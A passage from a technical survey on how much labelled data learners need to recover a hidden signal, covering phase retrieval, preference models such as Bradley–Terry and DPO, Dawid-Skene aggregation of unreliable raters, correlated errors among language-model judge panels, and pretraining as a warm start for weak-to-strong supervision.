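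For the ordinary squared error with capped labels, gradient descent provably recovers the signal exactly in a number of steps proportional to log d. The proof requires a random starting estimate of extremely small length. While the estimate is that short, its predictions are close to zero, and descent behaves like an eigenvector calculation on the label-weighted inputs, so the estimate turns toward the signal before it grows to full length. By the time it is long enough for its predictions to matter, it is inside the basin, and refinement begins. The theorem doesn't give the constant in front of d, so we can't use it to compare descent with message passing's 1.13. The simulations that illustrate the theorem used δ = 10.

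### When the loss surface points to the signal

Other researchers have studied what information descent can get from the curvature of the loss. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature, and the eigenvector for its most negative eigenvalue gives the direction in which the loss curves downward most sharply. In phase retrieval, the Hessian is a weighted sum of the matrices xxᵀ, with weights that depend on the labels and the current predictions, so it can undergo a BBP transition when there is enough data.

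Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, tracked the Hessian during descent. Above a critical sample ratio, it has a downward direction toward the signal early in the run, while the loss is still high. That direction can later disappear, and the estimate then ends in a bad minimum. In infinite dimensions the early direction doesn't help, because the estimate's initial overlap with the signal is zero and doesn't have time to grow before the direction vanishes. In finite dimensions the overlap starts at about 1/√d and grows exponentially. Bonnaire and colleagues found that descent then recovers the signal at sample ratios well below the infinite-dimensional threshold, even when the dimension is very large.

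This makes simulations hard to compare with theory. Maillard and colleagues note that, at some sample ratios, matching the infinite-dimensional behaviour up to a given time would require a dimension exponential in that time. They instead held the overlap at a chosen value for 60,000 steps while the loss fell in all other directions, then released it. This removes the early advantage. Descents held at zero overlap began to succeed at about δ = 4, close to where the theory predicts that typical false minima gain a downhill direction toward the signal. The highest minima gain one earlier, at about δ = 2.8. Descent thus succeeds well below the δ ≈ 7.5 at which the predicted minima disappear. The surface may still contain very many points that look like traps, but descent can succeed if the ones it reaches have a downhill direction toward the signal.

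Maillard and colleagues also started runs with some overlap with the signal. These succeeded with less data, and the threshold fell quickly as the initial overlap rose. With enough data, even runs that failed to recover the signal ended with more overlap than they had at the start. The theory correctly predicted that the threshold would fall, but gradient descent from a warm start succeeded at lower sample ratios than the calculation implied. Maillard and colleagues suspect that the discrepancy comes from finite-size effects and an approximation in how they count minima.

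The size of the model also changes the loss surface. Annesi and colleagues gave the student more hidden units than it needs to represent the signal and examined the Hessian at a random start. Extra units usually lowered the amount of data at which the Hessian first points toward the signal. For a very wide student and the best choice of loss, this threshold falls to δ = 1/2, the value below which no method works. They attribute this to a wide student averaging the surface over many random positions at once. A spectral method can be interpreted in the same way, since for a suitable T its matrix is a Hessian averaged over random starts.

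There are exceptions in which additional units slightly raise the predicted threshold, though finite-size effects mostly hide them. A more important limitation is that the calculation covers only the surface at the start of descent. Success also depends on the minima that descent encounters later, and Annesi and colleagues leave open how additional units affect those.

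## Which kinds of judgment have a threshold at all

The thresholds for PCA and phase retrieval have the same cause. In both problems, reversing the hidden direction leaves the data looking the same, so the first-order signal, the correlation between the data and the direction, is zero. An algorithm then has to use second-order information such as variance, which noise can hide completely. Most feedback does have a first-order signal. If a rater tends to approve work that has more of some quality, approval correlates with that quality, and averaging the labels picks up the correlation with any amount of data.

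### A supervisor who is right 60% of the time

The estimator that averages inputs multiplied by their labels can serve as the student again. Write z = x·θ* for the projection on the hidden direction. For any kind of label y, the average settles along θ* at

c = E[y·z],

the first-order signal. The random pushes in the other directions leave a perpendicular part with a squared length of about E[y²]/δ. The overlap therefore satisfies

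overlap² = c² / (c² + E[y²]/δ),

which is positive at every δ above 0 unless c = 0. The formula follows from the exact mean and error of this average, which Plan, Vershynin and Yudovina (2014), in *High-dimensional estimation with geometric constraints*, derive for Gaussian inputs.

Suppose a supervisor judges a linear concept correctly 60% of the time, with independent random errors. The label's net agreement with the sign of z is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the average size of z is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so c = 0.2√(2/π) ≈ 0.16. Because the labels are +1 or −1, E[y²] = 1. At δ = 10 the squared overlap is 0.0255/(0.0255 + 0.1) ≈ 0.20, so the overlap is 0.45 and the student answers about 65% of new questions correctly. At δ = 100 the overlap is 0.85 and the accuracy is 82%.

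The student still needs a minimum amount of data to beat its supervisor. Here it matches the supervisor at δ ≈ 4.1. This break-even point isn't a detectability threshold, since the overlap is positive below it and grows smoothly through it. The break-even point is lowest for the worst supervisors, at about 3.9 for one barely better than chance and about 23 for one who is right 90% of the time. Although a poor supervisor is easier to beat, the student needs 25 times as many labels from the 60% supervisor as from a perfect one to reach any given overlap. In 10,000 dimensions, δ = 100 means a million judgments.

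Prior knowledge can reduce the number of labels needed. When only s of the d entries of θ* are nonzero, Plan and colleagues keep the s largest entries of the average and discard the rest. The number needed then grows with s·log(2d/s) instead of d. For 10 nonzero entries out of 10,000, s·log(2d/s) is about 76, before multiplying by a constant factor.

Each step of the derivation rests on an assumption. The perpendicular components cancel because the label depends on the input only through z. The inputs must have equal variance in every direction, or the average tilts toward the high-variance ones, though ordinary regression can correct for this. Finally, c must not be zero. The rater's exact link function doesn't matter. Plan and colleagues stress that their estimator never uses it, and that when measurements are noisy, an unknown nonlinearity often adds little error. For example, if a score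 is the projection plus Gaussian noise, recording only whether it is positive multiplies the number of labels this average needs by π/2, a 57% increase.

### Preference comparisons

Raters often compare two responses instead of scoring one. The standard model of such comparisons, called Bradley–Terry, gives each response a reward r and sets

P(rater prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_B − r_A))).

Suppose the reward is linear in some features of the response. When two responses are compared, the input x is the difference between their feature vectors, and the difference in reward is proportional to x·θ*. Each comparison is then a measurement in a single-index model with a logistic link.

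This link always has a first-order signal. Suppose we code a preference for B as +1 and for A as −1, and let f(z) be the average label at projection z. The values z and −z are equally likely, and together they contribute z·(f(z) − f(−z)) to c, which is positive whenever f is increasing. Ben Arous and colleagues prove a general version for Gaussian inputs, which covers maximum likelihood estimation with any smooth, strictly increasing link that doesn't grow too fast.

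If the rater has no bias toward the response shown first, comparisons also lack the symmetry that makes averaging fail in phase retrieval, where x and −x systematically get the same label. Swapping the two responses turns x into −x and reverses the verdict.

Bradley–Terry raters make most of their mistakes on close calls, where z is small and a wrong label has little effect on the average. They are therefore more informative than an equally accurate supervisor who errs as often on obvious cases as on close ones. At 60% accuracy, c is about 0.25 for a Bradley–Terry rater, compared with 0.16 for that supervisor.

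| Sample ratio δ | Student's accuracy, errors equally likely on every item | Student's accuracy, Bradley–Terry errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 58% |
| 10 | 65% | 71% |
| 100 | 82% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 96% |

The second student overtakes its supervisor at δ ≈ 1.75.

### Preferences with an unknown link

Real raters may not follow a logistic curve. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used training method, assumes that they do. Kallus removes the assumption by starting from the goal of training, which is to maximise reward while keeping the model close to a reference model. In the most common version of this goal, the best model raises the reference model's probability of each response in proportion to e^(r/β), where β is a constant. Rearranging gives

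r = β·log(best model's probability / reference model's probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

When a rater compares two responses to the same prompt, the prompt term cancels, so the verdict depends on a single number, the difference between the two log-ratios. The unknown link function absorbs β, which gives a single-index model.

Kallus proposes three training methods that work without knowing the link and proves that, under his assumptions, the trained model approaches the best one as data accumulate. One of the three recovers the index only up to its sign, which could produce a model that minimises reward. Kallus fixes the sign by checking that the index correlates positively with the verdicts, which uses the first-order signal directly. In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, DPO got worse as the true link moved away from the logistic curve, while the method that estimates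 the link by regression did best throughout. A small test on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters gave results in the same direction, but a reward model and a chosen link generated its preferences, so it is weak evidence about human raters.

DPO had trouble with the wrong link when Kallus trained neural networks, whereas Plan and colleagues could ignore the link. Their result relies on Gaussian inputs and one fixed direction, so ignoring the link is probably safe only in that simpler setting.

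The theory leaves the main question about thresholds partly open. It assumes that training finds the best possible fit to the comparisons, so it describes how much data would be enough for an ideal optimizer but doesn't show that gradient descent finds that fit. It also assumes that the class of models contains the best model and that the randomness in a verdict doesn't depend on the responses. Kallus notes that if the randomness does depend on them and only its median stays at zero, one can generally learn little more than which response has the higher reward. The theory also doesn't separate the reward a developer intended from the one that explains the verdicts, so a consistent preference for long answers would become part of the reward.

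### Judgments whose first-order signal cancels

Some ordinary judgments have an ideal point in the middle. Tone, for example, can be too blunt or too flattering. Suppose a rater scores it as −(z − a)², where a is the ideal. If the ideal is the average response (a = 0), errors on both sides lower the score equally and c = 0. The average of the labelled inputs then contains no information about the direction. *Estimation in high dimensions* (2014) says estimation is often impossible in such cases. Phase retrieval is an exception, because spectral methods work there.

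A small shift in the ideal is enough to break exact cancellation. For this score c = 2a, so an ideal only a tenth of a standard deviation from the average response gives a signal about three quarters as strong as the 60% supervisor's, once the scores are centred (comparing c² relative to the labels' variance). At a hundredth of a standard deviation, averaging still works in principle but needs about 5,000 labels per dimension to reach an overlap of 0.7. A second-order method would need far fewer. Having no threshold therefore helps little in practice when c is tiny.

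Cancellation is harder to avoid when a verdict depends on how two qualities combine. For example, a rater who checks whether an answer's confidence is appropriate passes confident correct answers and hedged wrong ones, but fails hedged correct answers and confident wrong ones. If correctness and confidence vary symmetrically and independently, neither correlates with the verdict on its own.

Troiani, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models*, analyse labels of this kind, which depend on several hidden directions. By their test, a direction can be learned at any δ if knowing the label shifts the expected projection on it. The product of two signs, as in the confidence example, fails this test, and message passing needs δ above π²/4 ≈ 2.5. For the product of three or more signs the threshold is infinite, so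 no constant number of labels per dimension is enough. The proof that the algorithm succeeds above the threshold assumes it starts with a small hint about the directions. Troiani and colleagues conjecture that a random start also works, and their simulations in 500 dimensions support this.

Random errors raise such a threshold. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the same formula multiplies it by 1/0.2² = 25, to about 62 labels per dimension. With that many labels from an equally unreliable supervisor, a student learning a linear concept reaches 79% accuracy, while a student learning the confidence rule is only beginning to do better than chance.

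Learning an easier criterion can help with learning a harder one. When Troiani and colleagues add z₁² to the product of three signs, message passing finds the first direction at δ ≈ 0.58. Once its estimate has some overlap with that direction, the rest of the problem behaves like a product of two signs, and the other two directions become learnable at δ ≈ 2.5.

### The information exponent

Ben Arous and colleagues classify labels with one hidden direction by the lowest order at which they correlate with it. The first-order correlation is with z, the second-order one with z² − 1, the third-order one with z³ − 3z, and so on. These are the Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with each other when z is Gaussian. The information exponent k is the first order at which the correlation is nonzero. If c₁, c₂, … are the correlations with the normalised polynomials and m is the student's overlap,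 the expected squared error of a student with the correct link is

constant − 2(c₁²m + c₂²m² + c₃²m³ + …).

Near m = 0 the lowest surviving power dominates, so the push toward the signal is proportional to m^(k−1). In d = 10,000 dimensions, a random start has m ≈ 0.01, so apart from constants the push is 1 for k = 1, 0.01 for k = 2 and 0.0001 for k = 3. One-pass stochastic gradient descent from a random start needs on the order of d measurements for k = 1, d log d for k = 2 and d^(k−1) for larger k, up to further logarithmic factors. For k = 1, 2 and 3, that is roughly 10,000, 90,000 and 100 million measurements.

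Small changes to the link can change k. The label z³ has k = 1, but z³ − 3z has k = 3, because E[z⁴] = 3 and 3E[z²] = 3 cancel in its correlation with z. The second link decreases between z = −1 and z = 1. An increasing link always has k = 1, so monotone preferences avoid the added difficulty of a larger k.

A wrong assumption about the link can also prevent recovery. Ben Arous and colleagues show that if the labels follow z² − 1 and the student fits a straight line, the expected loss is the same in every direction, so training moves randomly and doesn't learn the true direction. In another example, the student's link agrees with the true one at second order but has the opposite sign at fourth order. The student's overlap with the true direction rises to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and stays there.

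Random errors by the supervisor do not change k. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* that the exponent depends only on the average label at each z. Independent label flips shrink that average without changing its shape, so the amount of data needed grows by a constant factor and the power of d stays the same.

### Transforming labels and reusing data

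The information exponent applies when the student uses the labels unchanged. Transforming them first can help a lot. With y = z³ − 3z, a label above 2 requires z above 2, and a label below −2 requires z below −2. The student can therefore replace labels above 2 with +1, labels below −2 with −1, and all others with 0. This discards about 95% of the labels, but the average of what remains has an overlap of 0.85 at δ = 10, while the same average on the original labels recovers nothing.

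Damian and colleagues define the generative exponent, k*, as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. Two broad classes of fast algorithms need on the order of d^(k*/2) measurements, and never fewer than order d. An efficient algorithm matches this bound. Brute-force search needs only order d measurements, so there is an information–computation gap whenever k* is above 2. The yes-or-no label that Mondelli and Montanari constructed to defeat spectral methods has k* = 4.

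| Label | Information exponent | One-pass descent from a random start | Best fast algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any increasing function of z | 1 | d | d |
| z² | 2 | d log d | d |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | d² | d |
| Mondelli and Montanari's yes-or-no label | 4 | d³ | d² |

The last row matters for oversight because yes-or-no verdicts are two-valued labels. Any transformation of such a label only rescales and shifts it, so the two exponents are always equal. A developer who collects only approvals, or only pairwise choices, therefore can't use this remedy. It remains available with graded scores, or with several independent verdicts on the same item, because their total is a graded score.

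Ordinary training can transform labels without anyone designing it to, when gradient descent uses the same example twice. The first step adds a multiple of y·x to the weights, which changes the prediction on x by that multiple times y‖x‖². Since ‖x‖² is about d, even a step of size 1/d changes the prediction noticeably. The second gradient therefore contains powers of y such as y², as it would if the labels had been transformed. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) describes this amplification by a factor of d. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) proves that, with reused batches, a two-layer network learns any polynomial link from about d measurements, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that batches are reused on a particular schedule and that the layers are trained separately.

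*From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) shows that the benefit of reusing data depends on the learning rate, and that training again depends on the information exponent if the update lacks the right power of y. According to *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024), symmetric links cannot be learned from order d measurements in any fixed number of steps. Kovačević and colleagues note that no transformation brings the exponent of a symmetric link below 2. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* reports that heavy noise can create a large statistical-to-computational gap even where the generative exponent looks favourable, which is a concern for a weak supervisor who judges by an ideal point.

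### The order depends on the features

One objection is that the order of a concept depends on both the judgment and the student model's features. The confidence rule is second-order if the student represents confidence and correctness separately, but it is linear, with no threshold, if the student already has a feature for "confidence matches correctness". Calling human feedback first-order is therefore a claim about the student's features as well as the rater.

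The objection is right, but changing the features can increase the number of labels needed. A developer can make any second-order concept linear by adding all products of pairs of features. In 10,000 dimensions that creates about 50 million new features, so one label per dimension now means about 50 million labels. The change avoids this increase only if the model already has the useful combination among a modest number of features. Whether pretraining supplies that combination is an empirical question. A warm start would also remove the need for most of the extra labels the exponent requires.

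A developer can check for a first-order signal before having enough labels to learn the concept. The developer splits the labels into two halves, computes the average of y·x in each, and takes the inner product of the two averages. Its expected value is c², because the random parts of the two halves are independent. With 10,000 uncorrelated features of equal variance and the 60% supervisor at δ = 10, this value is more than ten times its standard error, even though a student trained on the same labels would reach only 65% accuracy. A value near zero suggests that the concept is higher-order in these features or that the verdicts are close to noise. A clearly positive value shows only that some direction in the features predicts the verdicts. A rater's preference for long answers would also produce a positive value.

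## Combining many unreliable raters

Testing labels for a first-order signal requires features of the inputs, and so did training every student discussed so far. When several raters judge the same items, their pattern of agreement can show which raters are reliable and which answers are probably right, without any knowledge of the true labels or the items' content. This is the most literal application of recovery theory to human judgment, because the table of answers is itself a hidden signal plus noise.

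### Truth and reliability as one signal

Suppose N raters each answer yes or no on M items. Write v_j for the true label of item j, coded as +1 or −1, and p_i for the probability that rater i answers correctly. The rater's edge over chance is r_i = 2p_i − 1, which is 0.2 for someone who is right 60% of the time, 0 for a guesser and −0.2 for someone who is right only 40% of the time. On average, rater i's answer on item j equals r_i·v_j, so the whole table is

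Y = r vᵀ + noise.

The first term has rank one because each row is the list of true labels multiplied by one rater's edge. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a model of this kind in 1979. Their model assumes that the raters' errors are independent given the true labels. In its general form, each rater has a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each answer for each true label. The "one-coin" version gives each rater a single accuracy instead.

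If raters make errors independently, we can measure their reliability without an answer key. Suppose raters A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. Agreement minus disagreement is then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Under the model, each of these is the product of the two raters' edges, where a rater's edge is the probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong. A's squared edge is therefore 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so A's edge is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 60% for C. *Spectral Clustering for Crowdsourcing with Inherently Distinct Task Types* (Mandal, Kong and colleagues, 2023) reviews a method by Bonald and Combes that does this for every rater, using the most informative pair of other raters each time.

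Once the accuracies are known, the best rule is a vote in which a rater with accuracy p has weight log(p/(1 − p)). A 90% accurate rater then outweighs five 60% accurate raters combined, and a rater who guesses at random has zero weight. A rater who is usually wrong gets a negative weight and is as useful as one who is right that often. But agreement between raters determines only the squares of their edges over chance. Reversing every label and every edge leaves the table of agreement rates unchanged, so finding the sign requires other information.

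### The threshold in an evenly divided crowd

Suppose every rater has an edge of the same size r, but half are helpful and half contrary, and nobody knows which are which. The two groups cancel out in a majority vote, so only second-order information remains, as in phase retrieval.

Start from a guess at the labels that has a small overlap m with the truth, and score each rater by how well their answers match it. Over M items, the rater's edge contributes about r·m·M to the score and chance contributes about √M. The squared overlap between these scores and the true edges is therefore about r²M·m². Next, score each item by the raters' answers, weighted by the raters' scores. This step multiplies the squared overlap by r²N. One full round thus turns m² into r⁴NM·m², and the overlap grows only if r⁴NM exceeds 1, that is, if

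r > (NM)^(−1/4).

Schmidt and Zdeborová obtain the same growth factor from message passing. The threshold is a form of the BBP transition for rectangular tables.

With 100 raters and 100 items, the edge must exceed 0.1, so the helpful raters must be right more than 55% of the time and the contrary ones less than 45%. With 10,000 items, 51.6% is enough for the helpful raters. These figures assume that every rater answers every item. If each rater answers a random quarter of the items, the required edge doubles.

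Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee good labels. Even someone who knew which camp each rater belonged to could label only about 62% of items correctly from 100 raters with 51.6% accuracy. Extra items help identify the raters, but only more raters or better ones add evidence about any one item.

### Majority vote as a warm start

Most crowds are presumably better than chance on average, and for them the threshold disappears. With N raters, the votes on an item add up to N times the average edge in the direction of the truth, with a random spread of about √N. If 100 raters average 52% accuracy, their edge of 0.04 is well below the divided crowd's threshold for 100 items. Yet their majority is right on about 66% of items, and the vote totals have an overlap of 0.37 with the true labels, which is already a warm start. Comparing each rater with the majority gives a first estimate of reliability,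 and a vote weighted by these estimates then improves the labels. Schmidt and Zdeborová note that the threshold also disappears when one true label is known to be more common than the other.

A majority vote can be less accurate than a method that weights raters by their estimated reliability. Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, consider a crowd of N raters in which a few are perfect experts and the rest guess. The majority vote does well only if the number of experts is well above √N. In a crowd of 10,000, it is right about 84% of the time with 100 experts and 54% with 10. The Dawid-Skene estimator gives little weight to the guessers, and its error falls exponentially with the number of experts. The theorem requires more items than the square of the number of raters. It also assumes that the average rater beats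 chance, which settles the overall sign of the labels.

### When nearly everyone guesses

A crowd with very few informed raters can have an information–computation gap. Schmidt and Zdeborová study a case with as many items as raters, where 2% of raters are informative, half of them helpful and half contrary. At some noise levels, the answers contain enough information to estimate the labels, but message passing ends with zero overlap. This "hard phase" appears when fewer than about 5% of raters are informative if there are four times as many raters as items, and fewer than about 8% if there are four times as many items as raters. The problem resembles sparse PCA because nearly all the entries of r are zero.

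A slight imbalance between helpful and contrary raters, or between the two labels, shrinks the hard phase, and a wide range of larger imbalances eliminates it. But it can persist even when all the informative raters are helpful. In one simulation with 10,000 raters and 10,000 items, 1% of the raters were informative, all of them helpful. Belief propagation, a more exact relative of message passing, still reached a worse solution from an uninformed start than from the truth. So a crowd that beats chance on average has no detectability threshold, but a better starting point can still lead to a better solution.

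### A spectral estimate followed by expectation maximization

The usual way to fit the Dawid-Skene model is expectation maximization (EM). EM uses the current confusion matrices to compute how probable each label is for each item, then re-estimates the matrices from those probabilities, and repeats. Each round increases the likelihood, but the likelihood is nonconvex, so EM can stop at a poor solution. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) addresses this by computing a spectral estimate first, as researchers do in phase retrieval.

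Zhang and colleagues split the raters into three groups and average the answers within each group. Since raters' errors are independent given the true label, the joint statistics of the three groups depend only on the groups' average confusion matrices and on how common each label is. Decomposing the three-way table of these statistics recovers both. The decomposition doesn't show which recovered column belongs to which label, so they assume that each group, on average, gives the correct label more often than any particular wrong one. Comparing a single rater's answers with those of a group the rater isn't in then gives that rater's own confusion matrix, and EM starts from these individual matrices.

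They prove that if the initial matrices are accurate to within a fixed tolerance and there are enough raters and items, one round of EM labels every item correctly with high probability. The number of raters must exceed 1/D, up to logarithmic factors, where D is the average information one rater's answer gives for telling apart the two most easily confused labels. For yes-or-no questions and raters who are right 60% of the time, 1/D is about 12. With fewer than 1/(4D) raters, every method mislabels a constant fraction of items in the worst case. The bound on the number of items is a much less useful guide to how many are needed, because it grows with the thirteenth power of a quantity that is large when the groups of raters barely distinguish the labels.

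The table gives error rates from the experiments. The simulation had 100 raters with accuracies between 30% and 90%, who each answered about a fifth of 1,000 questions. The other data came from human crowds.

| Data | Majority vote | EM from majority vote | EM from spectral estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 18.9% | 7.7% | 7.6% |
| Bird species | 24.1% | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| Textual entailment | 10.3% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
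| Document quality | 34.9% | 30.0% | 29.8% |
| Dog breeds | 19.6% | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| Web search relevance | 26.9% | 15.7% | 15.9% |

Estimating reliability helps in every row, but the spectral start makes almost no difference to the final error, as expected if majority vote is already a warm start. The spectral estimate adds a guarantee, and in the simulation it also made EM converge faster.

Even when errors are independent, the model can fail if a rater's accuracy depends on the kind of item. Gao and Zhou describe an example by Nihar Shah in which half the raters are 80% accurate on common items and guess on rare ones, while the other half do the reverse. EM gives most of the weight to the first half and so labels the rare items badly, whereas majority vote makes exponentially few errors on both kinds. To address this problem, Mandal and colleagues first sort the items into two types,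 then fit the raters separately on each. This improved the labels on most of the datasets they tried.

### Panels of language-model judges

Developers now often use several language models as judges and combine their scores, which is the same statistical problem. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, fits a model related to Dawid-Skene. Each item has one hidden quality, and each judge has a sensitivity to it and a set of cut-offs between ratings. On a five-point scale, this takes 5 parameters per judge, compared with 25 cells in a confusion matrix. Ahn tested five judges on news summaries that experts had rated, and measured the rank correlation with the experts' ratings.

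| Summaries judged | Plain average | Dawid-Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| 50 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.550 |

Learning whom to trust helps a little, and with few items the simpler model retains more of the gain.

Dawid-Skene did worse in other tests. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) combined the verdicts of 11 to 20 small models. Dawid-Skene beat majority vote on preferences between summaries, 70.5% to 60.0%, but on two sets of preference pairs from the PKU data it scored about 55%, compared with 70% for majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Majority vote scored 72.0%, Dawid-Skene 70.7% and the best single judge 71.8%. A simulation with the same individual error rates but independent errors predicted about 94%.

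Shared errors can cause such failures. Suppose the judges all like long answers to some degree. The table then becomes

Y = r vᵀ + b uᵀ + noise,

where u records which items have the longer answer and b records how strongly each judge responds to length. Dawid-Skene allows for only one hidden pattern. If the length pattern is the stronger of the two, EM can mistake it for the truth and give the most biased judges the largest weights. CARE allows for several hidden factors, and its better version scored 78% and 73% on the PKU sets. To decide which factor is quality, it relies by default on the strongest variation the judges share, the same assumption that fails in PCA when length varies more than honesty. Zhao and colleagues suggest a small set of human ratings when that assumption is doubtful. No such method can remove a misconception that every rater holds equally, because nothing in the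 table distinguishes it from the truth.

### How many independent judges a panel contains

Researchers have started to measure how far real judges depart from independence. They record which items each judge gets wrong and compute the correlation ρ between the errors of each pair. If ρ averages the same value across n judges, the panel's average error rate fluctuates as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

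independent judges. However many similar judges join, this number never exceeds 1/ρ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured it for small open models and for three leading commercial ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports it for a panel that labels e-commerce data.

| Panel | Judges | Average ρ | Effective judges | Upper limit 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
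| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 configurations | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of judges doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. A majority vote of their three commercial judges was 93.3% accurate, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven with 3.8 effective judges. Correlation between judges mainly makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. The three commercial judges all erred on the same item 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In Kohli's test, 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if the judges were independent. A developer who trains only on unanimous labels therefore removes many of the judges' individual mistakes but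 keeps the ones they share.

Hard items explain little of this. When Kohli let each judge's error rate vary with item difficulty, this explained only 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%, or 13.5% with a finer division of difficulty. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might hope. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, but Kohli found a difference of only 0.05, and the three most correlated pairs in that study each combined judges from different families.

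Better models also seem to share more of their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of 130 models, correcting for the agreement accurate models would show by chance. Similarity rose with capability, even between models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. It also describes two models with no publicly known connection that gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed. These results come from tasks with known answers, so errors could be more or less correlated on work that nobody can check.

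Human raters look more independent, though the comparison is biased in their favour. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. But Kohli treats the annotators as interchangeable and takes the majority label from 100 of them as the truth, so a mistake that most of them make doesn't count as an error.

Even in theory, adding judges may not make the combined verdict reliable. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a case in which every judge beats chance, but for one of the two true labels the judges' answers tend to be correlated and are sometimes all wrong. A rule that assumes independence treats their near-unanimity as decisive, and its error rate stays above a fixed level however many judges are added. A rule that accounts for the correlation becomes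 almost perfect, because the correlation itself reveals the label. In practice the correlation has to be learned, and Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate the judges' shared errors and choose the voting rule.

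## Pretraining as a warm start

When developers combine raters, their only evidence is the table of answers. A pretrained student has also learned from a very large amount of unlabelled text, so in recovery terms, pretraining could provide a warm start before the student sees any labels.

### How many labels a warm start saves

*Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Pre-training and Transfer Learning via Single-Index Models* (Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen, 2025) compares one-pass stochastic gradient descent on correct labels from two starting points: the top principal component of unlabelled inputs and a random direction. The d-dimensional inputs have covariance I + λvvᵀ, and the spike v overlaps with the target direction θ*. Starting from the principal component, slightly more than order d labels are enough to recover θ*. If the target's information exponent is at least 3, so that the labels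 have no first- or second-order correlation with θ*, the random start fails with fewer than about d² labels. In 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constants, the principal component start needs a little over 10,000 labels, and the random start needs at least 100 million. The paper also proves a similar reduction in labels when the starting point comes from training on a related task.

A stranger result concerns a spike that points exactly along the target. One might expect this to help a random start, but it can trap it, so that no practical number of correct labels gets it out. An example shows how. Take the link z³ − 3z, a spike of strength λ = 1, and a student direction of length one. Half the expected squared error, as a function of the student's overlap m, is

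constant + 9m² − 66m³ + 13.5m⁴ + 7.5m⁶.

This loss rises until m is about 0.09 and then falls until m = 1. A random start in 10,000 dimensions has an overlap of about 0.01, so descent pushes it back toward zero. A spectral start with an overlap above 0.09 descends to the target. The 9m² term appears because turning toward the spike makes the student's projections larger and its predictions more extreme before they match the labels well enough to compensate.

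Methods other than pretraining can also overcome this barrier. *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (2023) also reports that training can fail on spiked inputs if it doesn't account for their covariance, and shows that a normalization similar to batch normalization, a standard step in neural networks, fixes the problem. For some spikes whose strength grows with the dimension d, rescaling the updates by the inverse covariance reduces the number of labels needed from just over d³ to just over d. Both remedies use knowledge of the input distribution, which unlabelled data can supply.

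### A supervisor that points the wrong way

Yao and colleagues add a weak supervisor to this setting. The true label is f(x·θ*), where f has an information exponent of at least 3. The supervisor uses the same f but a different direction, which has a fixed positive overlap with θ*. Like the earlier toy supervisor with a fixed wrong rule, it makes only systematic errors, which recur on the same kind of input. The student starts from the top principal component of the unlabelled data and takes one small step per weak label, rescaling its estimate to length one after each step.

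Pretraining is necessary in this model partly because the model assumes a high exponent. Under that assumption, the failure result of Jones-McCormick and colleagues applies with order d labels, so a student without pretraining stays near zero overlap even if it trains on true answers, and any supervisor with positive overlap beats it. Yao and colleagues argue that a high exponent suits hard skills such as complex reasoning. But an increasing link has exponent 1, and a student can then learn from a random start with order d labels. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other theoretical models allow amplification without pretraining.

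The central step of the proof is an inequality that holds in a region around the target, the set of directions whose overlap with θ* is at least some constant τ. Write G(θ) for the gradient of the expected loss on the supervisor's labels. Then

G(θ)·(θ − θ*) ≥ μ‖θ − θ*‖² − φ‖θ − θ*‖.

The constant μ > 0 measures how sharply the true loss curves. The constant φ bounds the difference between the gradient on the supervisor's labels and the gradient on true labels. If φ = 0, the inequality is the basin condition from phase retrieval. With a biased supervisor, it guarantees a pull toward θ* only while the student is more than φ/μ away from θ*.

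The theorem then needs four conditions:

1. The spike is strong enough for PCA to find v with an overlap above τ.
2. The spike is close enough to the target that the PCA estimate also has an overlap above τ with θ*.
3. The supervisor's bias is small, with φ ≤ μ√((1 − τ)/2).
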